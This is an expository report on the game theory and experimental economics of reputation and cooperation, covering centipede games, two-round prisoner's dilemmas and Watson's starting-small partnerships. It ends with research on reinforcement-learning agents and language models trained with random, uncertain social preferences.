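Suppose a player with concern weight α faces a large pot of L and a small pot of L/4. If it takes, the outcome is worth L + αL/4 to it. If it passes and its partner takes at the next move, it gets L/2 and its partner gets 2L, which is worth L/2 + 2αL. Passing is better if

α > 2/7

The comparison is the same at move 4, where passing also halves the player's own payoff and gives its partner 2L. If the partner passes too, the pots keep growing and passing is even better. A player with α above 2/7, which we call an altruist, therefore passes at every move, whatever it expects its partner to do.

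Not every prosocial player is an altruist in this sense. A player that dislikes unequal outcomes has a reason to take at once, because the gap between the two pots starts at 30 cents and doubles with every pass.

### How few altruists are enough

A selfish first player can take $1.60 at move 3. If it passes, an altruistic partner will give it $6.40 and a selfish one will leave it $0.80. If it thinks its partner is an altruist with probability μ, it passes if

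6.40μ + 0.80(1 − μ) ≥ 1.60

which means μ ≥ 1/7.

If μ starts below 1/7, selfish second players act like selfish trustees with a weak reputation in the trust game. They pass at move 2 just often enough that a pass raises the first player's belief to 1/7. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a pass at move 2 is 7μ.

With a belief of 1/7, a selfish first player expects $1.60 at move 3 whether it takes or passes. At move 1 it therefore passes if

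1.60 × 7μ + 0.20(1 − 7μ) ≥ 0.40

which means μ ≥ 1/49. In a six-move game, the same reasoning gives 1/343 for the first move.

Unlike in the trust game, either player may be an altruist here. If 5% of all players are altruists and nobody makes mistakes, the four-move game goes as follows:

| Move | Chance that a selfish player passes | Chance that any player passes | Share of games that end here |
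|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first player) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 (second player) | 32% | 35% | 65% |
| 3 (first player) | 10% | 14% | 30% |
| 4 (second player) | 0% | 14% | 4% |

In the remaining 1% of games, nobody takes. A selfish first player expects about $0.69 and a selfish second player $0.80, compared with $0.40 and $0.10 if everyone knew that all players were selfish. Most of this gain comes from selfish players who pass, since only one player in twenty is an altruist.

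Unconditional altruists cannot support a reputation equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a selfish player can exploit them in every round. In the centipede game, taking ends the game, so a selfish player can exploit its partner only once and gains by waiting until the pot is large. A selfish player also has a reason to look altruistic to a selfish partner, because the partner may then pass in the hope of taking a bigger pot later.

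### The 1992 experiment

McKelvey and Palfrey recruited 138 students from Caltech and Pasadena City College. According to Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), each person kept the same role throughout a session and met each partner only once, so nobody could build a reputation from one game to the next. Some sessions used the four-move game, some used a six-move version, and some were played for larger amounts of money.

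The first player took the larger share of the pot on the first move in 7% of four-move games, 1% of six-move games and 15% of high-payoff games, according to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*. Only one of the 138 participants took at every opportunity, and nine always passed. Most people passed at their first move and became more likely to take as the pot grew. Later games in a session tended to end sooner.

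McKelvey and Palfrey explained these results with a model in which 5% of players are altruists and everyone knows this. The model also needed two kinds of error: players sometimes choose the wrong move, and some misjudge how likely their partner is to be an altruist (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016, *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*).

If 5% of players were altruists and nobody made errors, nobody would take at move 1, because 5% is well above the threshold of 1/49. Yet about 20 of the four-move games ended there. Errors in belief can explain this, since a selfish player who thinks that fewer than about 2% of people are altruists takes at once. In the six-move game, a selfish player takes at once only if they think the share is below about 0.3%, which fits the much lower rate of immediate taking. Errors in play help explain why more games than predicted reached the end without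 anyone taking. The error-free equilibrium puts that share below 1%, but it was about 3.5% in the experiment (23 of 662 games).

The model fits the high-payoff result less well. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the thresholds of 2/7, 1/7 and 1/49 unchanged, so the model doesn't explain why immediate taking doubled. People may care less about a partner's payoff when their own sacrifice is larger, or think harder when more money is at stake. Different people played each version, so the result may also reflect differences between the groups.

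The nine people who always passed make up 6.5% of participants, which is close to the estimated share of altruists. But some of them may have been selfish people whose partners took the money first.

Levine provides more independent support for altruism. He first estimated how altruism and spite are distributed from experiments on the ultimatum game. Those data gave little information about how altruistic the altruists were, so he estimated that from the last move of the centipede game. He then predicted the earlier moves without adjusting anything further, and the predictions were generally consistent with how people played. Levine also found that so many people gave money away at the last move that a selfish player did best to stay in the game as long as possible. By the calculation above, this requires more than one in seven second players to pass at move 4.

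### Passing without altruists

At any move, a selfish player gains by passing if its partner will pass next with probability at least 1/7, whether the partner does so out of altruism, through confusion or by accident. This makes it hard to distinguish altruism from error using data from this game alone.

Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) separated them by changing the payoffs. The two pots started equal, and each pass moved money from one to the other without adding any. A pass could benefit the partner only at the player's own expense, so even an altruist should take at once unless it values its partner's payoff more than its own. Over half the games nevertheless went beyond the first move, although they all ended early.

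Fey and colleagues rejected the altruist model in favour of *quantal response equilibrium*, in which everybody makes mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more, and players take each other's mistakes into account. A player may then pass early in the hope that their partner is error-prone. The model fitted both sets of experiments, and Palfrey told Engineering & Science that "you don't have to hypothesize altruists."

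People pass in the constant-sum game even though altruism gives them no reason to, but experiments that measure preferences directly have found that altruism can matter when a pass doubles the money. Paul Healy asked people how much they valued the outcomes of three games with growing piles of money, what they expected their partners to do, and what they thought their partners expected. Both values and expectations varied widely. Healy concluded that players are rational but unsure of each other's preferences, much as McKelvey and Palfrey had proposed.

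Another explanation is limited foresight. A player that looks only two or three moves ahead may pass until the end of the game is that close. Experiments with chess players, who are practised at looking ahead, give mixed support for this. As Iriberri and colleagues recount, Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that chess players took much earlier than students did. However, they took earlier against other chess players than against students, so what they expected of their partner also mattered. Levitt and colleagues later found that chess players who reasoned backwards in other games failed to do so in the centipede game.

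People also pass when they don't have to reason move by move. In a 12-move game, Rosemarie Nagel and Fang Fang Tang had both players choose in advance when they would take. The results were much like McKelvey and Palfrey's.

*Level-k* models instead assume that people reason only a few steps about each other. A level-1 player assumes that its partner picks a stopping point at random, a level-2 player assumes that its partner is level-1, and so on. In the six-move game, a level-1 first player expects $7.45 from always passing and $0.40 from taking at once, so it always passes. This player is selfish and calculates correctly, but it passes because it is wrong about how its partner will play.

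Iriberri and colleagues designed 16 centipede games to tell these explanations apart. In some the total grew, in others it shrank, stayed constant or went up and down. They had 151 people play all 16 without any feedback, and then estimated which model best described each person:

- Level-k reasoning described around 60% of participants.
- Quantal response equilibrium described just under 30%.
- The selfish equilibrium, in which players always take at once, described about 10%.

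When Iriberri and colleagues allowed concern weights to vary, their model classified about 8% of people as altruists, with an estimated weight of only 0.22. That is below 2/7, so these people would take at once in McKelvey and Palfrey's game too. When the researchers added a version of McKelvey and Palfrey's model, it described about one in ten participants, but only if those participants believed that 68% of others were altruists, not 5%.

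This is strong evidence against the idea that people start out with a correct belief in a few altruists and calculate their moves from it. It is weaker evidence about experienced players, because the participants never saw how any game turned out. There may also still be some altruists. In theory, they need to make up only 2% of players to change how everyone else plays the four-move game, and a survey of 151 people can easily miss a group that small.

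Altruism is also only one possible source of doubt about a partner's preferences. Klaus Zauner (1999) fitted McKelvey and Palfrey's data with a model in which players know their own preferences but may be unsure of their partner's, which could include motives other than altruism, such as a dislike of ending the game or enjoyment of the gamble. The model can explain why selfish players pass, but because it allows for all these motives, it doesn't identify what their partners want.

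Elmshauser, in *Altruism and Ambiguity in the Centipede game*, keeps altruism but drops the sharp division into altruists and selfish players. Players differ by degrees in how altruistic they are and in how they respond to ambiguity (not knowing the relevant probabilities). The model fits the experimental data better than McKelvey and Palfrey's two-type model. It has a single equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, and so avoids one of the less plausible features of the original account, that selfish players have to randomise with exactly the right probabilities.

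### Distrust that experience doesn't correct

All the equilibria with altruists assume that players know roughly how many altruists there are. Playing many times may not teach them this, because a player who takes early never finds out what its partner would have done. Suppose that 20% of second players would pass at move 4, but a selfish first player believes that only 10% would. It takes at move 3, although passing would earn it $1.92 on average instead of $1.60. Nothing it sees contradicts its belief, so it can go on making the same mistake indefinitely. Theorists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which players' beliefs have to be right only about what they observe.

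Gamba and Regner (2019), in *Preferences-dependent Learning in the Centipede Game*, tested whether this happens. They measured the social value orientation of 256 students and classified 139 as prosocial and 117 as selfish, meaning that their angle fell below the usual dividing line. A week later the students played a six-move centipede game for forty rounds with changing partners. Passing at the last move reduced a player's payoff by little enough that many people would do it. A selfish player gained by passing if the probability that its partner would pass next was above 1/3.

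Players in some groups saw only the results of their own games. Others also saw statistics on how everyone in the opposite role had played in the previous round. Players moved in turn in half of the groups and chose in advance when to take in the other half. When players chose in advance, the public statistics included what their potential partners had planned to do, even at moves that few games reached.

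The table shows the results for players who chose in advance, over the last ten rounds:

| | Selfish players who passed | Prosocial players who passed | Partners who would pass next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 5, own results only | 22% | 54% | 38% |
| Move 5, public statistics | 65% | 54% | 37% |
| Move 4, own results only | 31% | 68% | 43% |
| Move 4, public statistics | 87% | 74% | 58% |

Partners would have passed more than a third of the time in every case, so passing was the better choice even for someone who cared only about money. Most selfish players who saw only their own results still took. Selfish players who saw public statistics were passing as often as prosocial players after about ten rounds. The share of partners who would pass at the last move hardly changed, so the increase in passing by selfish players was not a response to more generous partners.

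The players' stated beliefs partly support this explanation. In the final round, people who had seen only their own results underestimated how often their partners would pass late in the game, while people who had seen public statistics did not. But prosocial players underestimated it too. Selfish players in the first role were more pessimistic than prosocial ones, though the difference was marginally significant (p = 0.06). Much of the gap in behaviour may therefore arise because the same pessimism keeps selfish players from passing but not prosocial players, who have another reason to pass.

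When players moved in turn, selfish and prosocial people behaved similarly even without public statistics. Gamba and Regner suggest that seeing a partner pass makes some selfish people want to return the favour, while seeing a partner take makes some prosocial people angry enough to take earlier next time, though they didn't measure these emotions. The clearest evidence for lasting distrust among selfish players therefore comes from a version of the game in which nobody sees a partner's move before choosing.

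The experiment also raises a problem for the assumption that concern weights are fixed. The dividing line between selfish and prosocial people corresponds to an α of about 0.41, well above 2/7. If these students' scores gave their true concern weights, more than half of them would pass at every move of McKelvey and Palfrey's game, where the estimated share of altruists was 5%. The students answered questions about hypothetical money, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. People who divide money generously in a questionnaire apparently put less weight on a partner's payoff when the two are competing for a pot.

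Publishing aggregate results encourages passing only if they show more passing than players expected. Gamba and Regner cite an experiment by Zacharias Maniadis in which publishing such results made people take earlier. When Maniadis raised only the payoff for passing at the last move, publishing them made people take later.

Publishing the share of second players who would pass at the last move could well reduce cooperation in McKelvey and Palfrey's six-move game. When Iriberri and colleagues included it among their 16 games, 22% of first players planned to pass at every move. Among second players who planned to keep passing until the last move, only about 7% planned to pass there too. That is about half the 1/7 needed to make passing at the first player's last move worthwhile for a selfish player, so any selfish people among the 22% would have a good reason to take if they knew the figure.

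## Starting with small stakes

In the centipede game, the stakes double with every pass, but real partners can often choose how much to risk at first and how much to keep for later. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) asked how to divide the stakes between the two meetings when players meet exactly twice and don't know each other's types.

The game has two rounds. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to keep x points or give their partner 3x. They see the result of the first round before playing the second. If both give, each gets 3x, and if both keep, each gets x. If only one gives, that player gets nothing and the other gets 4x. These payoffs make each round a prisoner's dilemma. The values of x for the two rounds add up to 10, and λ is the second round's share of that total. With λ = 0.8, for example, x is 2 in the first round and 8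 in the second.

### Types as thresholds

A player's type in this model is a threshold t. The player prefers to cooperate when it believes the probability that its partner will cooperate is above t. (Andreoni and Samuelson call this threshold α, but this report uses α for the concern weight.) A player with t below 0 is a committed cooperator, which prefers to cooperate in a single round whatever it expects its partner to do. A player with t above 1 is a committed defector, and selfish players belong to this group. Players with t between 0 and 1 are conditional cooperators.

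A player's concern weight describes what it wants, and together with the payoffs and its beliefs determines how it behaves. Its threshold describes only how it behaves under one set of payoffs, whatever its motive. With payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, players who differed only in concern weight would all be either committed cooperators or committed defectors. But a player with a bonus b for mutual cooperation has a threshold of 1/b, so a bonus of 2 gives a threshold of one half.

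In a single round, players below some cutoff cooperate and players above it defect. The probability of meeting a cooperator is therefore the share of players below the cutoff. A player at the cutoff must be indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the cutoff must equal this share.

In the main example, thresholds are spread evenly between −1/2 and 3/2. A quarter of players are committed cooperators, a quarter are committed defectors, and the share of players with thresholds below t is (t + 1/2)/2. This equals t only at t = 1/2, so half the players cooperate, and no other level of cooperation can last. If players expected no cooperation, 25% would still cooperate. If they then expected 25%, 37.5% would cooperate, and the share would keep rising toward one half. The committed players rule out outcomes where everyone cooperates or everyone defects because they expect others to, which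 can otherwise occur in simultaneous play.

### What the first round reveals

More players cooperate in the first round when a second will follow, because cooperating makes their partner more likely to cooperate later. If the stakes are equal in both rounds, the first-round cutoff in the example rises from 0.5 to about 0.88, and 69% of players cooperate.

If both players cooperate, each learns that the other's threshold is below 0.88. Committed cooperators make up 36% of those who cooperated, so players with thresholds up to 0.36 will also cooperate again. Including them raises the expected share of cooperators to 62%, and repeating this reasoning raises it to 81% and soon to 100%. The second-round cutoff is therefore 1, and mutual cooperation always continues.

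If both defect, each learns that the other's threshold is above 0.88. Only 19% of such players have a threshold below 1. Even if all of that 19% cooperated, cooperation would be too rare for any of them to be willing to cooperate, so the cutoff falls to 0 and both players defect again.

If only one agent cooperates, it learns that its partner is reluctant and expects the partner to defect, so it cooperates again only if it is a committed cooperator. The partner puts the chance of that at 36% and defects, because its threshold for cooperating is above 0.88.

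### Cheap to try and cheap to fake

A small first stake limits what a player can lose by trusting the wrong partner. But it also means that a committed defector gives up little by cooperating once so that it can exploit its partner when more is at stake.

In the example, these effects balance at λ = 2/3. Cooperating instead of defecting changes a player's utility, per unit staked, by half the difference between its partner's probability of cooperating and its own threshold. Suppose that everyone with a threshold below 1 (75% of players) cooperates in the first round. If a player with t = 1, the most reluctant of the conditional cooperators, also cooperates, its utility falls by 1/2 × (1 − 0.75) = 1/8 per unit staked in that round.

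In return, its partner's chance of cooperating in the second round rises from 25% to 75%. A defector gains 1/8 per unit staked if its partner cooperates rather than defects, so this 50-point rise is worth 1/16 per unit staked in the second round. That gain equals what the agent gives up in the first round when the second stake is twice the first.

Below λ = 2/3, a larger second stake leads more conditional cooperators to cooperate on the first stake, and they cooperate again if their partner did. Above 2/3, committed defectors also start to cooperate on the first stake. The table follows from the example's formulas. Joint payoffs can range from 20 points, if nobody ever cooperates, to 60.

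| λ | Cooperate in round 1 | Cooperate again after mutual cooperation | Cooperate in round 2 overall | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | – | 40.0 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 100% | 56% | 44.9 |
| 2/3 | 75% | 100% | 63% | 46.7 |
| 0.8 | 85% | 71% | 55% | 44.5 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 42.0 |
| 1 | – | – | 50% | 40.0 |

At λ = 0.8, about 41% of committed defectors cooperate in the first round, so cooperation is weaker evidence of good intentions. When λ is 8/9 or higher, everyone cooperates in the first round, and the second round is no different from a single exchange between strangers. Andreoni and Samuelson report that joint payoffs rise until λ reaches 2/3 and eventually fall back to their starting level.

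Most of the gain comes from having two rounds that both matter. Splitting the stakes equally adds 4.9 points over a single round, and choosing the best split adds only another 1.7.

### The experiment

Andreoni and Samuelson had 110 students play 20 of these two-round games each, always with a new partner, for a total of 1,100 games. A computer drew λ at random for each game.

| λ | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 2 | Average joint payoff |
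|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | – | 25.4 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 27% | 27.4 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 0.4 | 24% | 22% | 29.2 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 0.7 | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 0.8 | 76% | 14% | 30.6 |
| 0.9 | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |
| 1 | – | 10% | 24.2 |

In games where both rounds counted, players cooperated 44% of the time in the first round and 20% in the second. In the last ten games, these figures fell to 35% and 11%. Joint payoffs were highest at λ = 0.6, and a curve fitted to all the games peaks at 0.65. Andreoni and Samuelson conclude that the second stake should be one and a half to two times the first.

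First-round cooperation rises gradually with λ, with no sudden jump, which is evidence for a wide spread of types. If 10% of players used tit-for-tat and the rest were selfish, there would be a jump at a λ of about 0.77. A selfish player that cooperates first loses x in the first round and gains 3x in the second if its partner uses tit-for-tat, so all selfish players would defect at first when λ was below that value and cooperate at first when it was higher.

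But part of the rise has nothing to do with the future. In the second round, 14% cooperated when it was worth 5 points and 38% when it was worth 1. Nobody had a later round to prepare for, so people were evidently more willing to cooperate when they had less at stake. This contradicts the model's assumption that multiplying all payoffs by the same number leaves a player's threshold unchanged. The future still matters a good deal, because 42% cooperated in the first round when it was worth 5 points and 78% when it was worth 1.

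The model is less accurate about what follows mutual cooperation. It predicts that players who have both cooperated will do so again unless λ is high. In games where both rounds counted, 232 pairs cooperated in the first round, but only 26 of them cooperated again in the second. Mutual cooperation followed by defection was rare when λ was low, which Andreoni and Samuelson see as striking support for the model. However, mutual cooperation must itself have been rare in those games, because so few people cooperated in the first round. With λ at 0.3 or below, chance alone would have produced mutual cooperation in about 8 of 297 games.

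Expected gains also can't explain most of the early cooperation at equal stakes. A player who cooperates in the first round gives up 5 points, and a partner's cooperation in the second is worth 15, so cooperating early must raise the chance that the partner cooperates by at least 33 percentage points to break even. Since 42% of players cooperated in the first round and 14% in the second, early cooperators could at best have broken even, and only if all second-round cooperation had gone to them. These players must have been too optimistic about their partners or have valued cooperation for its own sake.

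### Letting the players choose

In the follow-up experiment *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) let the players set the stakes. Each player in a pair proposed a split of the stakes between rounds, and the computer used one of the two proposals without revealing whose it was. In the first six games, 36% of players on average put more than half of the stakes in the second round. In the last six of the twenty games, 54% did. In a separate session of forty games, the share rose from 45% to 64%.

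Players also earned more from sensible splits when they had chosen them. In the last ten of the twenty games, joint payoffs were about 19% higher when players had chosen a λ between 0.4 and 0.6 than when the computer had drawn one in that range. Perhaps proposing such a split signals a willingness to cooperate. In those later games, players who had proposed a λ in this range were more likely to cooperate when they could tell that their partner had too, although this effect didn't appear over all twenty games. People who propose such splits may also be more cooperative to begin with.

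If the split a player names signals their type, the signal is fragile, because players lose nothing by naming a split. Andreoni and colleagues point out that in one equilibrium, players of every type name the same split, so it reveals nothing about their type.

### Partnerships without a fixed end

Joel Watson's theory applies the same idea to partnerships that can last indefinitely. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999), two partners who are unsure of each other jointly decide the stakes over time. "Good" types can cooperate forever once they know each other, while "bad" types will eventually betray their partner. A good type can also be selfish, if it gains so little from betrayal that continued cooperation is worth more.

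The reason stakes must rise slowly is easiest to see in a version with only one hidden type. *Essays on Reputation Dynamics in Agency Relationships, Venture Capital Markets* (Hua, 2024) analyses this version in a chapter written with Watson. In each period, a principal sets the level of trust, a. If the agent cooperates, both get a. If it betrays the principal, it gets a multiple of a, the principal loses a multiple of a, and the relationship ends.

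Suppose that players value the next period 0.9 times as much as the current one, and that a bad agent gets 20a from betrayal when the stakes are a. Cooperating forever at constant stakes is worth only 10a, so this agent will betray eventually. If it waits one period, it gets a now and 20 times the new stakes next period, discounted by 0.9. Waiting is better if the stakes are about to rise by more than 1/18, or 5.6%. A principal that raises the stakes faster than this gives every bad agent a reason to betray it later for more.

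Cooperation can be possible however pessimistic the principal is, if the stakes start low enough and rise slowly enough. Suppose that the principal loses 4a when an agent betrays it and that only 1% of agents are good. The principal breaks even in any period in which a fifth of the remaining agents betray. At that rate, all the bad agents are gone after 21 periods. If the stakes rise by 1/18 in each period and reach their full level once the bad agents have left, they can start at about a third of that level. If only one agent in 10,000 is good, the trial takes 42 periods and the stakes start at about a tenth of their full level.

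*Starting Small and Commitment* reaches the same conclusion for partners who are both unsure of each other, and finds that the types separate quickly in the best equilibria. This result depends on the partners keeping to their plan. Once some bad types have left, the remaining partners have reason to be more optimistic and may want to raise the stakes ahead of schedule. Bad types who foresee this will wait for the higher stakes. Watson's 1999 paper therefore looks for a plan that partners would not want to renegotiate, and finds that only one equilibrium meets this condition. In that equilibrium, the partners start small.

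As in the trust game without a known last round, good types cooperate here because defecting could lose them future cooperation. In the two-round game, however, the only players who cooperate in the second round are those who prefer to cooperate even when no more rounds follow.

### What the advice depends on

Andreoni and Samuelson consider only equilibria in which cooperating early makes the partner more likely to cooperate later, but others exist. In their counterexample, everyone defects in the first round, and players assume that anyone who unexpectedly cooperates is a committed defector. Cooperating in the first round then lowers the partner's chance of cooperating in the second from 50% to 25%, so nobody does it.

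They present this example with equal stakes, but the arithmetic contains a slip. The most committed cooperators, with t = −1/2, would gain 1/4 per unit staked by cooperating in the first round and lose only 5/32 per unit in the second, so they would cooperate. The equilibrium does exist once λ reaches 8/13 (about 0.62), so it is possible at λ = 2/3, the split the example recommends. Joint payoffs in that equilibrium would be 33.3 points instead of the expected 46.7, and 33.3 is less than the 40 points from putting everything in one round.

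Andreoni and Samuelson exclude such equilibria because they find them counterintuitive. Levine's rule attributes an unexpected move to the type that loses least by making it. This rule would also exclude this equilibrium, since the most committed cooperators lose least. The experiment mildly supports the exclusion, since partners cooperated in the second round 22% of the time with players who had cooperated in the first, compared with 17% for players who had defected.

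The best ratio of stakes also depends on the mix of types. The example's ratio of 2/3 is close to the 0.65 found in the experiment, but this is partly luck. The example predicts 50% cooperation in a single round, whereas only about 12% of participants cooperated when just one round counted.

Starting with small stakes can lower joint payoffs overall if most partners are trustworthy. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) compares indefinitely repeated trust games in which senders could choose among three levels of trust with games in which they could only trust fully or not at all. In the baseline game, full trust that the receiver honours is worth 98 points to the pair and low trust only 54, so the pair loses 44 points in each round the sender spends testing a trustworthy receiver. Senders who would trust fully if the only alternative were no trust may prefer to start with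 low trust when they can, which protects them but lowers the joint payoff. Allowing gradual trust raised joint payoffs in only one of the experiment's four pairs of games, where some receivers were computers that always defaulted and senders gained relatively little from honoured trust.

Starting small is simpler when the doubt is about a partner's ability rather than intentions. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models a firm in a rich country that can place a trial order with a supplier in a poorer one before investing in a large project. Neither side knows whether the supplier can do the work, so the supplier has no type to conceal. The drawbacks of starting small are then the expense of the trial and the delay, which make it worthwhile for the firm only when a supplier's prospects are middling. The firm does better to invest at once in a very promising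 supplier and to look elsewhere if the chances of success are poor.

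## Learning agents trained with uncertain concern for one another

The players so far came to each game with some idea of how a partner might behave, but a *reinforcement learning* agent starts with none. It acts almost at random at first, and an algorithm then raises the probability of the actions that led to more reward. The reward is normally the agent's own payoff, so a designer who adds part of a partner's payoff to it changes the agent's type.

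### Why selfish learners tend to defect

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2. The players move at the same time, and each round has a 0.1 chance of being the last, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. Selfish agents can sustain cooperation in this game, as a comparison of tit-for-tat with constant defection shows:

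| Expected total payoff | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays tit-for-tat | 20 | −2 |
| Agent always defects | 4 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat is the better of the two strategies if the partner plays it with probability at least 1/9. But untrained agents don't reciprocate. Each cooperates about half the time whatever the other has just done, so defecting earns 2 more in every round and doesn't reduce later rewards. Both agents therefore learn to defect, and once they do so nearly all the time, neither meets a partner that rewards cooperation. Baker points out that a learner trained against a fixed tit-for-tat program does learn to cooperate.

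Selfish learners often end in mutual defection, but some learn to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that agents can learn a cooperative strategy called "Pavlov" by playing against themselves and learning a value for each action. Pavlov repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), isolated pairs of selfish learners end in mutual defection, but a population can reach cooperation if some members learn faster than others.

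Language models start with cooperative habits, but selfish training can remove them. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several models in three games, rewarding each model for its own payoff, and all of them ended up playing greedily.

### Why prosocial training is not enough

A designer could instead reward each agent for the sum of both payoffs, which gives it a concern weight of 1. With Baker's payoffs, any weight above 1/2 makes an agent an unconditional altruist, so this agent prefers to cooperate even with a partner that always defects.

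Piche and colleagues measured how prosocial agents fare against selfish ones. In one of their games, two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other, and the agents exchange messages before saying how many coins they want. Together they do best by always giving all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns each an average of 50. Prosocial agents, trained on the sum of both payoffs, earned 49.9 each when paired with each other. Against selfish agents they earned 17.5, while their partners earned 50.6. Two selfish agents earned 27.5 each, so prosocial agents did worse against a selfish partner than selfish agents did.

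Baker also objects that agents trained only with cooperators have no experience of defection, so nobody can predict how they will respond to it.

### A random amount of concern, seen through noise

Baker, who worked at OpenAI, kept prosocial rewards in training but changed them in every episode and partly hid them from the agents. The method, *randomized uncertain social preferences*, puts into practice an idea like that of Kreps and colleagues, that doubt about a partner's preferences can lead to cooperation. In training, agent i receives

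r′ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ

where rⱼ is agent j's payoff in the game and wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i puts on it. (Baker calls the matrix of weights T, which here already stands for a payoff.) Each agent's weights add up to 1, so its concern weight for agent j is wᵢⱼ/wᵢᵢ.

At the start of an episode, the program divides the agents into groups, with every possible set of group sizes equally likely. Two agents therefore form a group in half of the episodes and are on their own in the other half. An agent on its own is selfish. For agents in a group, the program draws each weight uniformly at random from 0 to 1, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

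Suppose that agent A draws 0.6 for its own payoff and 0.4 for B's, while B draws 0.9 for its own and 0.1 for A's. Their concern weights are 0.67 and 0.11, and they receive the following rewards:

| A's move, B's move | Payoffs in the game | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperate, defect | −2, 4 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, −2 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
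| Defect, defect | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a single round, A prefers to cooperate and B prefers to defect, whatever the other does.

Neither agent sees these weights directly. Agent k receives a noisy reading of each one:

w̃ᵢⱼᵏ ~ N(wᵢⱼ, σᵢⱼᵏ), with σᵢⱼᵏ drawn evenly from 0 to σ_max

Each agent knows how noisy its own readings are, but not how noisy its partner's are. Suppose B puts a weight of 0.1 on A's payoff, but A, whose readings have a noise level of 0.5, reads it as 0.55. If the noise level is a standard deviation, a partner that weights both payoffs equally is only 1.8 times as likely to produce this reading as a selfish one. A therefore has to learn about B mainly from B's moves. If B's noise level is 0.05, B knows almost exactly how much weight A puts on B's payoff.

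An agent's row of weights is its type, and the program's draw plays the role of Harsanyi's lottery. Unlike Harsanyi's players, the agents aren't told the probabilities and can learn them only through experience. They also get only noisy readings of their own weights, so an agent may be unsure of its own type as well as its partner's.

This second kind of doubt gives agents a reason to reciprocate even in a single round. By cooperating, an agent lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4. If it puts weight w on its partner's payoff, its reward changes by

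−2(1 − w) + 4w = 6w − 2

In a group, w is 1/2 on average, so cooperating raises the reward by an average of 1. An agent on its own loses 2 by cooperating. An agent with no useful readings should therefore cooperate only if it puts the chance that the two are in a group above 2/3. A better-informed partner that cooperates makes this more likely, so it makes sense to copy that partner. A selfish agent with accurate readings can also gain by cooperating, because an uncertain partner may then believe the two are in a group.

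### Tests with selfish payoffs

In the tests, Baker removed all noise and the agents' concern for one another. Each agent put a weight of 1 on its own payoff and could see that its partner did the same. The agents no longer gained from each other's payoffs, so any cooperation came from habits learned in training. The tests lasted ten rounds, but the agents had no way of knowing this.

Averaged over ten training runs, agents trained selfishly settled on mutual defection, while agents trained with random concern for one another learned to cooperate with copies of themselves. They learned this faster when σ_max was higher. They also defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they had learned to reciprocate. Noise in training made this reciprocity more stable.

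In theory, these agents can cooperate without any doubt about each other, because the game has no known last round. Training with uncertain concern helps them find an equilibrium that already exists. Doubt may still affect how the trained agents behave, because Baker mentions that in most of the games they did better when told, falsely, that their readings were very noisy.

Not every form of random concern helps. When Baker made agents in a group share rewards almost equally and removed the noise, reciprocity never emerged. Each agent could then tell from the start whether it was in a group, so it could cooperate if it was and defect if it wasn't, with no reason to watch its partner. In the selfish test, it could tell that it was on its own.

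Baker also removed parts of the method one at a time. When both agents received identical readings with identical noise, so that a partner's move couldn't reveal anything new about the weights, they ended in mutual defection. When the noise levels were the same but the readings differed, agents cooperated with each other but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected, too. Reciprocity was much less stable if agents never trained against earlier versions of their partners. In the standard method, each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by an earlier version.

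### Reputations and teams

In the three-agent version, two randomly chosen agents played each round while the third watched. Baker then tested whether an agent would judge a partner it had only observed. The agent sat out until the last round, then played with a program that had always cooperated or always defected. Agents trained with noise usually cooperated with the program if it had cooperated with others and defected if it had defected. Agents trained selfishly, or with random concern but no noise, never learned to do this.

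In a harder test, an agent played several rounds with a cooperative partner, watched that partner play a constant defector, and then played both. The agent should cooperate with its old partner even if it has just seen that partner retaliate. Agents favoured the old partner, in some runs cooperating with it 60% more often than with the defector, but were far from perfect. They did much better when they trained more often against earlier versions of the agents. Baker later found that adding spiteful preferences to the training made reputations emerge much more reliably.

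In another game, five agents each chose a partner or sat out. Two agents that chose each other got 2 each. An agent that chose someone who didn't choose it back lost 2, and the agent it had chosen got 1. An agent could earn 3 by switching to a new partner that chose it back while its old partner still chose it. Selfish learners formed no pairs and earned nothing. Agents trained with random concern for one another formed pairs that often lasted nearly the whole game.

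Cooperation within a team can harm those outside it. In a simulated world with enough food for only two of three agents, two of them often worked together to keep the third away. In some settings, one agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Average reward was higher and there were fewer deaths than with selfish training, but the excluded agent benefited little.

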